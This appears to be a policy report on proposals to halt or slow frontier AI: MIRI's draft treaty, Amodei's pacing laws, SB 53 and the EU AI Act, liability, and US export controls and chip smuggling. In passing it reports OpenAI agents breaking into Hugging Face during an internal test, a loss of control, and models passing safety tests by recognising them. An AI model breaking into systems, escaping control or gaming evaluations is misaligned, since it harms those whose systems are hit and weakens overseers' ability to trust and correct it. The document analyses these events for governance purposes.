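Some of these precedents fit better than others. The caps on warships and warheads applied to things that governments owned and could count. The precedent for keeping research secret is weaker, because American courts never settled whether the 1946 law is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to publish the principle of the hydrogen bomb. That case might have settled the question, but the government dropped it. A ban on publishing AI research would probably face the same constitutional challenge.

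### States that stay out or leave

If a single superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, the agreement has to restrain even states that never sign it. MIRI concedes that under a partial agreement, the most cautious countries slow down while the reckless ones carry on. Researchers might move to a country outside the agreement, and a member might secretly shift its forbidden work there.

The first remedy is economic. Members could keep using and buying chips under supervision, and poorer members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chip-making equipment, and might lose the right to sell AI services to members. This could be quite effective because the United States and China have more than four-fifths of the AI compute sold in recent years, and the companies that make the essential tools and parts are mostly in US-allied countries. An outsider's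 existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

For a state that went ahead anyway, Article XII provides for sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, it allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes. The attacker would have to name its targets publicly and say what would make it stop. It could not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members would agree not to treat the strike as aggression, and the Security Council would review it.

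Leaving the agreement would be nearly as hard as defying it. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under control approved by the Council. Even after leaving, it could be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go further than any precedent they could readily find in past treaties. The United States Senate seems very unlikely to accept that America, which holds most of the world's AI chips, would have to surrender or scrap them to withdraw.

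Many people will expect Article XII to lead to war. MIRI replies that states which came to understand the danger might attack one another's data centres even without a treaty, and that inspections, quick procedures for disputes and written limits on force would give them better options. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of the kind former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

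Enforcing the treaty by military force is reasonable against a small country with one illicit data centre. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 without starting a world war. But force does little in the most important case, where the United States or China cheats, because neither can bomb the other without risking nuclear war. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft treaty invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article covers armed attacks, and a training run is not obviously one. A state that never signed the treaty would also not have agreed to its enforcement terms.

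The NPT's record is also worrying. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. The world has survived those failures, but on MIRI's premise it would not survive even one failure of a treaty against building superintelligence.

The scheme assumes that both superpowers want it. Eva B and co-authors assume the opposite, and propose that middle powers first form a coalition, then use trade restrictions to press others, including the superpowers, to join.

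### Two broader calls

Far more people have endorsed shorter and vaguer demands. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. It also urges them to make these red lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the same date. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Mary Robinson, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and the company Z.ai.

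The call does not include a ban on superintelligence. Its examples of possible red lines include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and releasing uncontrolled hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but the campaign endorses none of them and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This helps explain why it attracted such a wide range of signatories. Z.ai publishes the weights of models with considerable hacking skill, and until the red lines are defined, nobody can say whether that would cross one.

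The deadline is less than four weeks away. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking for agreed red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a new appeal on 24 November, with a timetable that runs well past the campaign's deadline. Two of the groups behind the call have also made a more specific request, joining AI Safety Connect in its *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

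The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, is closer to MIRI's position. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. At least 71,390 people have signed, including 5,000 through a parallel petition. The signatories include Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and the AI Safety Newsletter called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' polling found 64% agreement and 5% support for the status quo.

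The Statement doesn't say who would judge whether a consensus exists, or what to do about a country that ignores the ban. MIRI's draft explains in detail how to deal with such a country but leaves fairly open who would judge the consensus. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, agreement that the field's methods would work on a superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring.

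### How much doom the case needs

Most AI researchers do not think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues, who cite the survey, argue that even a 10% chance would be intolerable, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries insist on strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

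That is a good argument for drastic action, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that it doesn't matter who wins. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that somebody ends up in control of the most powerful technology ever made, and both governments will care very much who that is. A 10% risk also makes less drastic plans more attractive. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. Pausing for five years and then reassessing could be reasonable for someone who starts from a 10% risk, but not for someone who starts from 95%.

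The benefits of AI also matter more when the estimated risk is lower. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, so the main loss would be what better models could have done, above all in medicine. As a rough calculation, suppose, unrealistically, that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to an expected loss of over 800 million lives, or about thirteen years' worth of deaths. A halt that removed the whole risk would then save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about thirteen years.

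Realistic assumptions about medicine would justify a much longer halt, and so would any concern for future generations. Counting years of life rather than lives would also justify a longer halt, because most people who die in a given year are old. But a halt of several decades is not clearly worthwhile for someone who thinks the risk is 10% and cares mainly about people alive today.

### Who would hold the power

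The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse a system that gathers AI hardware into a few places, monitors training and tracks researchers. It argues that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence with very little public oversight. As safeguards, it proposes narrow powers, transparency and shared control between countries.

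This is a reason to prefer the treaty to doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the treaty has to concentrate power as much as it does. The two Council members could amend the agreement alone. Other states could attend review conferences and send recommendations, which the Council could ignore. An Indian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from an American and a Chinese official, while India would have no vote. Many states already resent the privileges of the five nuclear powers under the NPT, and this treaty would give special privileges to only two. The proposal does let other countries negotiate for a seat on the Council, and the argument for keeping the Council small is that it can act faster.

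### Missing political will and changing technology

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to halt AI development. MIRI replies that people can say this of many policies "right up until it suddenly isn't" true, and that a crisis or a near miss could change minds quickly.

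In the meantime, the draft sketches a hypothetical, gradual path. The two presidents would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The governments would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after taking these steps. Either government could take the early steps without believing that doom is likely.

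AI will keep advancing while governments negotiate. MIRI's draft describes its scheme as technically sufficient if governments adopt it at once, but warns that new methods could defeat it, especially methods that need far less compute. A month after publishing the draft, MIRI posted an analysis suggesting that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability might be falling 60-fold a year rather than threefold. Two years at that rate would reduce a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP to less than 3 × 10²⁰, which sixteen unmonitored H100s could perform in about five hours.

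The draft also concentrates on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence much. That assumption looks out of date now that AI systems help build their successors. An agreement signed today would therefore also have to control how people use existing models, which the draft was meant to avoid because it would require more invasive monitoring.

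## The case for regulating developers and slowing progress without stopping it

Governments can regulate the developers on their own territory without a treaty, and they can slow those developers down without stopping them. The most prominent advocate of this course is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In January 2026 he still thought slowing AI was basically impossible, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies and governments to try. Under his proposal, which he calls "pacing", developers would keep training better models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

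### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei changed his mind over the summer because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also thinks that extra time has become more useful. When a well-known open letter called for a pause in 2023, he saw no good use for one. Models then couldn't carry out a cyberattack or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

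His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. At Anthropic, they work in the company's offices on its laptops and may publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", as quoted by Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

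Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But access alone doesn't ensure that problems get fixed. The Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it collapsed in 2023, but did too little to make the bank fix them. An evaluator such as METR has less power than a bank supervisor because it can only publish its findings.

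In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, mainly China's, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

### Why companies ask for the government's help

A company that slows down by itself might only hand the lead to someone less careful. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), gives an example with illustrative numbers. If a company thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But every company can make the same calculation with itself as the careful one, and they can't all be right. A government can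 resolve this because it can bind them all at once.

Short of that, the companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a worthy purpose is not necessarily a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their next models by three months might look uncomfortably similar. Amodei therefore wants a narrow waiver for talks about safety, which the government would have to permit but would not have to attend. The European Commission has no equivalent. Constantin notes that it abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only soft safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

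David Sacks, who helps lead President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are asking for too much. He replied that they are the frontier, so they can simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as telling them to stop pretending that they need a waiver "so you can form a cartel".

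Sacks is right about much of this. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own models, and *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the July break-in. Competitors can probably already discuss many safety matters, too. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and companies can ask the Department in advance how it would treat a proposed agreement. But an agreement between rivals not to build a product, which Sacks recommends, is the kind that carries the greatest legal risk. Even with the Department's assurance, private plaintiffs could still sue for triple damages.

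The first reactions from the other companies were friendly. In a post reproduced by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*, Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only "Dario is right". Within a day, two of the largest developers had made the same public commitment. Google DeepMind had not yet made it, although Google employees had joined staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a July letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

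A waiver would let companies slow down together but wouldn't force any of them to. Amodei wrote in November that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger everyone, so he also wants legislation.

### Five principles for a law

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines a federal law with five parts. The first, risk assessment, would require a company to assess the dangers whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose any serious incidents (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Evaluators or regulators would see the sensitive details. Early assessment matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it. The July break-in happened during a test inside OpenAI, and a model that helps build its successor also does so inside the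 company.

Government agencies, or organisations they license, would then test each frontier model for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and other areas of national security. If the risk was unacceptable, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, so officials couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions. This proposal goes further than Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have let the government block or deter deployment and fine repeat offenders a rising share of their worldwide revenue.

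The third part would require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. These evaluators would make the other rules easier to enforce, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but not when it starts using one in its own research.

The fourth part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch. This would give people time to study each model before it influenced the next, and would limit a company to four to six rounds of this feedback loop a year. But the company could keep using its previous model in the meantime, and it might avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none "significant" by itself.

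The last measure is pacing in the narrow sense, in which the government would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds of ability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). A developer that solved its safety problems quickly could therefore advance quickly, which a fixed delay would not allow. However, officials would need to measure both ability and safety, and safety is hard to measure because a model may pass every safety test only because it recognised the tests.

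Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

### Rules already in force

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model at release, and send summaries of the risks from internally used models to the state. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers.

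The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

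| Amodei's principle | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Yes, including for internal use | Yes, mainly for models on the EU market |
| Outside testing | Developers must disclose any use of outside evaluators | The Commission may test a model itself or appoint experts |
| Embedded evaluators | No | No |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | No | No |
| Power to block a model | No | The Commission may restrict a model's sale or order its recall |

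California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report from August that put Anthropic's revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine for a company with that much revenue would be roughly $2 billion.

SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, but OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the agents' behaviour met that test. Amodei's first principle would leave less room for argument if Congress defined a serious incident broadly.

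### What liability adds

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has already done, so it can cover dangers that no regulator foresaw, without anyone having to list approved methods. Sacks thinks it already restrains AI companies enough. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* that he agrees with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and has said that a company releasing unsafe AI could face civil or even criminal proceedings.

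Amodei wants developers to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI law. Under that rule, the victims of an escaped agent would have to show what the developer should have done differently, perhaps from thousands of internal transcripts. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove fault. The EU applies strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, but claimants must still show that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to sue on some other basis.

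The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would go further than Amodei. On Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Pick Your Poison*, he preferred strict and perhaps criminal liability to laws about training techniques, because governments are too slow to undo a bad technical requirement. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he agrees with Amodei that liability alone isn't enough.

A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to avoid much larger harms. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company $10 billion but carried a 1% chance of doing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But if the company is worth $200 billion, its expected loss is only $2 billion, and the release still looks profitable. Liability works for harms that a company could survive paying for, but for much larger ones, somebody needs the power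 to block the release beforehand.

### How much Anthropic has slowed down

Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. Embedded evaluators already work there, and the White House has since endorsed similar steps for the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company did this mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and not in response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. He says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work.

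The six-week delay matters in an industry where, as Amodei points out, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it will slow Anthropic by less than six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues and, by his account, will make up some of the lost time. METR recently estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all of its research stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make nearly 1.8 times as much progress over twelve months as it did the year before.

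One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. People outside the company can't easily rule this out, but the embedded evaluators may be able to, which is a good reason for having them.

Anthropic has also adopted a version of the speed limit, but its waiting period is 14 days rather than 60 to 90. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of ability, so the 14-day waits would total 84 days. The 60 to 90 day waits that Amodei wants in law would total twelve to eighteen months, which is at least close to the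 year or two he hopes to gain.

### Who would benefit from the rules

Sacks has long accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic spreads fear of AI to get rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Amodei replies that the company tries to design proposals that slow down frontier developers and help their smaller competitors. Anthropic's earlier framework does exempt most of these competitors, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

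The charge fits the antitrust waiver better than the speed limit. A market leader would have little reason to invent a speed limit, since it applies first to whoever has the best model, and followers can catch up while the leader waits. Under the waiver, however, executives who may meet to discuss slowing down could also discuss prices, and Amodei's version would not require an official to be present. Requiring one, or publishing the minutes, would be easy and would answer much of the objection.

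Sacks also says that a regulator would create long queues of models awaiting approval, and would handicap the United States because China won't accept the same constraints. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. That shows competition can survive regulation, but it doesn't address the concern about China, because those restaurants don't compete with foreign ones under looser rules. His better point is that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on handling nuclear material.

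The two sides agree more than they appear to. In the interview reported by 凤凰网, Sacks called standards for transparency and audits a good idea, provided the auditors have no ties to any AI company, a condition he doubts METR meets. He rejects an industry-wide slowdown and a regulator whose approval companies would need.

### Whether it would be slow enough

Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver has to stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50 km/h, but after reading the sequel he revised this to 85.

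Mowshowitz objects to the plan's assumption that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks "very small". He says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but he thinks even the best current practice is woefully inadequate for superintelligence. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top" by setting an example that other companies will copy. To do that as a leading developer, it has to build ever more capable models, and Mowshowitz thinks this draws its rivals into racing towards superintelligence as well.

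The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. The group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

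Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and the benefits are great. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. So the dispute is largely about how long alignment will take, and neither side has strong evidence, because no one has aligned a superintelligence or proved that it can't be done. Someone who shares Lifland's estimate still has reason to support Amodei's law, because a government that wanted to halt development for years would need inspectors inside the companies and the legal power to block a training run. It would be better to have both in place beforehand.

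But competition from China would become a problem for the law sooner than Amodei's essays suggest. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. On Häggström's assumption of six generations, the waiting periods alone could add twelve to eighteen months. The net delay would be shorter if companies made good use of their older models while they waited, but it could still use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the United States found a way to hold China back.

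## The case for keeping the lead

Amodei would slow American developers for the sake of safety, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. Many people in Washington would rather protect that lead. They think a government's first duty in AI is to stay ahead, because a country that falls behind can't defend its citizens or influence what anyone else builds.

Keeping the lead has been American policy since President Trump returned to office. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares it to the race to the Moon.

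### What a lead would buy

Supporters of keeping the lead expect AI to decide which countries are rich and which can defend themselves. Amodei agrees on this point, and warns in a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026) that if Chinese projects led and kept their AI under control, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. The evidence so far is strongest for hacking. A government that had models like GPT-6.2 Astra six months before its enemy could search the enemy's networks for weaknesses while it repaired its own. The advantage is less clear in conventional war because, as Bauschard points out, somebody still has to build the drones, and China makes most of the world's small ones.

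The supporters also doubt that China would reciprocate any restraint. In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on, and Americans could then end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Nobody can test this prediction without making Beijing an offer, but a leader who is unsure how Beijing would respond won't want to risk the whole lead to find out.

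A leading nation can also set rules for others. The Action Plan states that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". The United States already has similar power over hardware. It can restrict what Dutch and Taiwanese companies sell to China because their products depend on American technology. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance warned other governments that buying from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

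For anyone who worries about accidents, the best argument for keeping the lead is that it gives the leader more time. Amodei reasons that each month the United States adds to its lead is another month it could spend on alignment. This argument works only if the leader uses the time that way. A government that opposes any slowdown can't cite the need for caution as its reason for wanting a bigger lead.

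### Doubters and worriers

Some people want the lead and think that Amodei and others exaggerate the dangers. Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He added that not all safety concerns should be dismissed.

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax’* (2026). In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sums up Trump's view in his posts that week as "whoever wins AI wins", and agrees with it. Leavy argues that a country can win by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would get in the way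 of both. The plan would require an owner who can withdraw a faulty model, and no owner can do that once anyone can download it. China is already ahead in open models, with three billion downloads of Qwen in six months.

Trump has since softened his tone. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he said that he and President Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He now seems to accept that there is some danger,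 but not that the United States should give up much to reduce it.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, rejects Amodei's approach for a different reason. In June 2025 he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says, and that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "America must win the global AI competition" and that open models help researchers make AI safer. Huang has an obvious financial interest, since Nvidia sells chips to most of those in the race and would probably sell fewer if they slowed down.

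Amodei accepts the dangers but still wants the United States to keep the lead. He expects Chinese projects to risk the loss of control that careful American companies try to prevent, and to gain military dominance if they avoid it. Bauschard finds this contradictory, because Amodei fears that AI will escape its makers yet assumes that it will obey the Chinese government. But Amodei allows for both outcomes and considers both bad. Bauschard also asks a related question that is harder to answer. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh armies, factories and energy supplies, why assume that the United States will still control it?

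### How export controls work

The doubters and the worriers mostly agree that export controls are the way to keep the lead, although Huang has long wanted looser ones. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell China the best AI chips or the equipment for making them. Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how the controls were extended by the Biden administration in its last weeks and by the Trump administration in its early days. For some goods, officials apply a "presumption of denial", refusing a licence unless there is an unusual reason to grant it, and for others they judge each application on its merits.

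The policy has changed direction several times since then:

- **January 2025:** The departing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and extend controls to some model weights. The Trump administration announces in May that it will withdraw the rule, and never enforces it.
- **April 2025:** Washington stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier rules. In August it allows them again in return for 15% of the revenue.
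- **December 2025:** Trump says that Nvidia may sell China the much stronger H200 if the government gets a 25% share.
- **January 2026:** A new rule ends the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips.
- **November 2026:** Three days before Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen, the government restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets its main threshold by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips that score below 21,000 can qualify. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800, while the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000 and so remains under the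 presumption of denial. Nine months after stopping H20 sales to China, the US government set conditions under which a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power could be sold there. The seller has to show that American customers won't wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. China may get at most one H200 for every two that go to customers in the United States.

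Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The controls covered chips shipped to China, but a Chinese developer could still use a chip in a Malaysian data centre over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Computing for shopping and social media recommendations is exempt. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence for advanced chips, because officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to end up elsewhere. American companies operating in those countries do not need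 one.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Commerce and the Treasury had been arguing. According to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore. Trump suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He would presumably have sided with Bessent if keeping the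 lead had been his top priority.

### The three bills in Congress

Congress may soon take some of these decisions out of the president's hands. On 8 December the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill that contain identical export control language from three bills, Stan (2026) reports in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*:

- **The MATCH Act** would give allies 150 days to match American controls on advanced chip-making equipment. After that, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. Anyone servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories would need a licence, except in factories that non-Chinese companies own. The rules would expire after five years.
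- **The AI Overwatch Act** would bar the Commerce Department from licensing any sale of top-end AI chips to Chinese companies, or to companies from other "countries of concern".
- **The Chip Security Act** would give the department a year to demand proof, such as audits or location checks, that nobody has smuggled the chips sold abroad.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) predicted that Congress would pass the package within days. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded lawmakers to drop a similar measure from the defence bill. This time Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), published the day Huang testified to the committee.

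The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. This would change little at first, since officials already start from a presumption of denying applications to sell those chips. But during that time no president could offer them to China in exchange for a trade deal.

### Smuggling

The chip export controls are much stricter on paper than in practice. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimates, perfect enforcement would have left China with about two-thirds of what it has.

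Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written statement, he said that no company can stop smuggling alone and that he believes Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer who would divert them.

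Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, which rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At about $31,000 for an H100, $12 billion would buy nearly 390,000 of them, more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025. This is an upper limit on what Megaspeed could have diverted, because chips that stayed in Malaysia were not smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. American prosecutors are looking into the company, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about where its servers were going.

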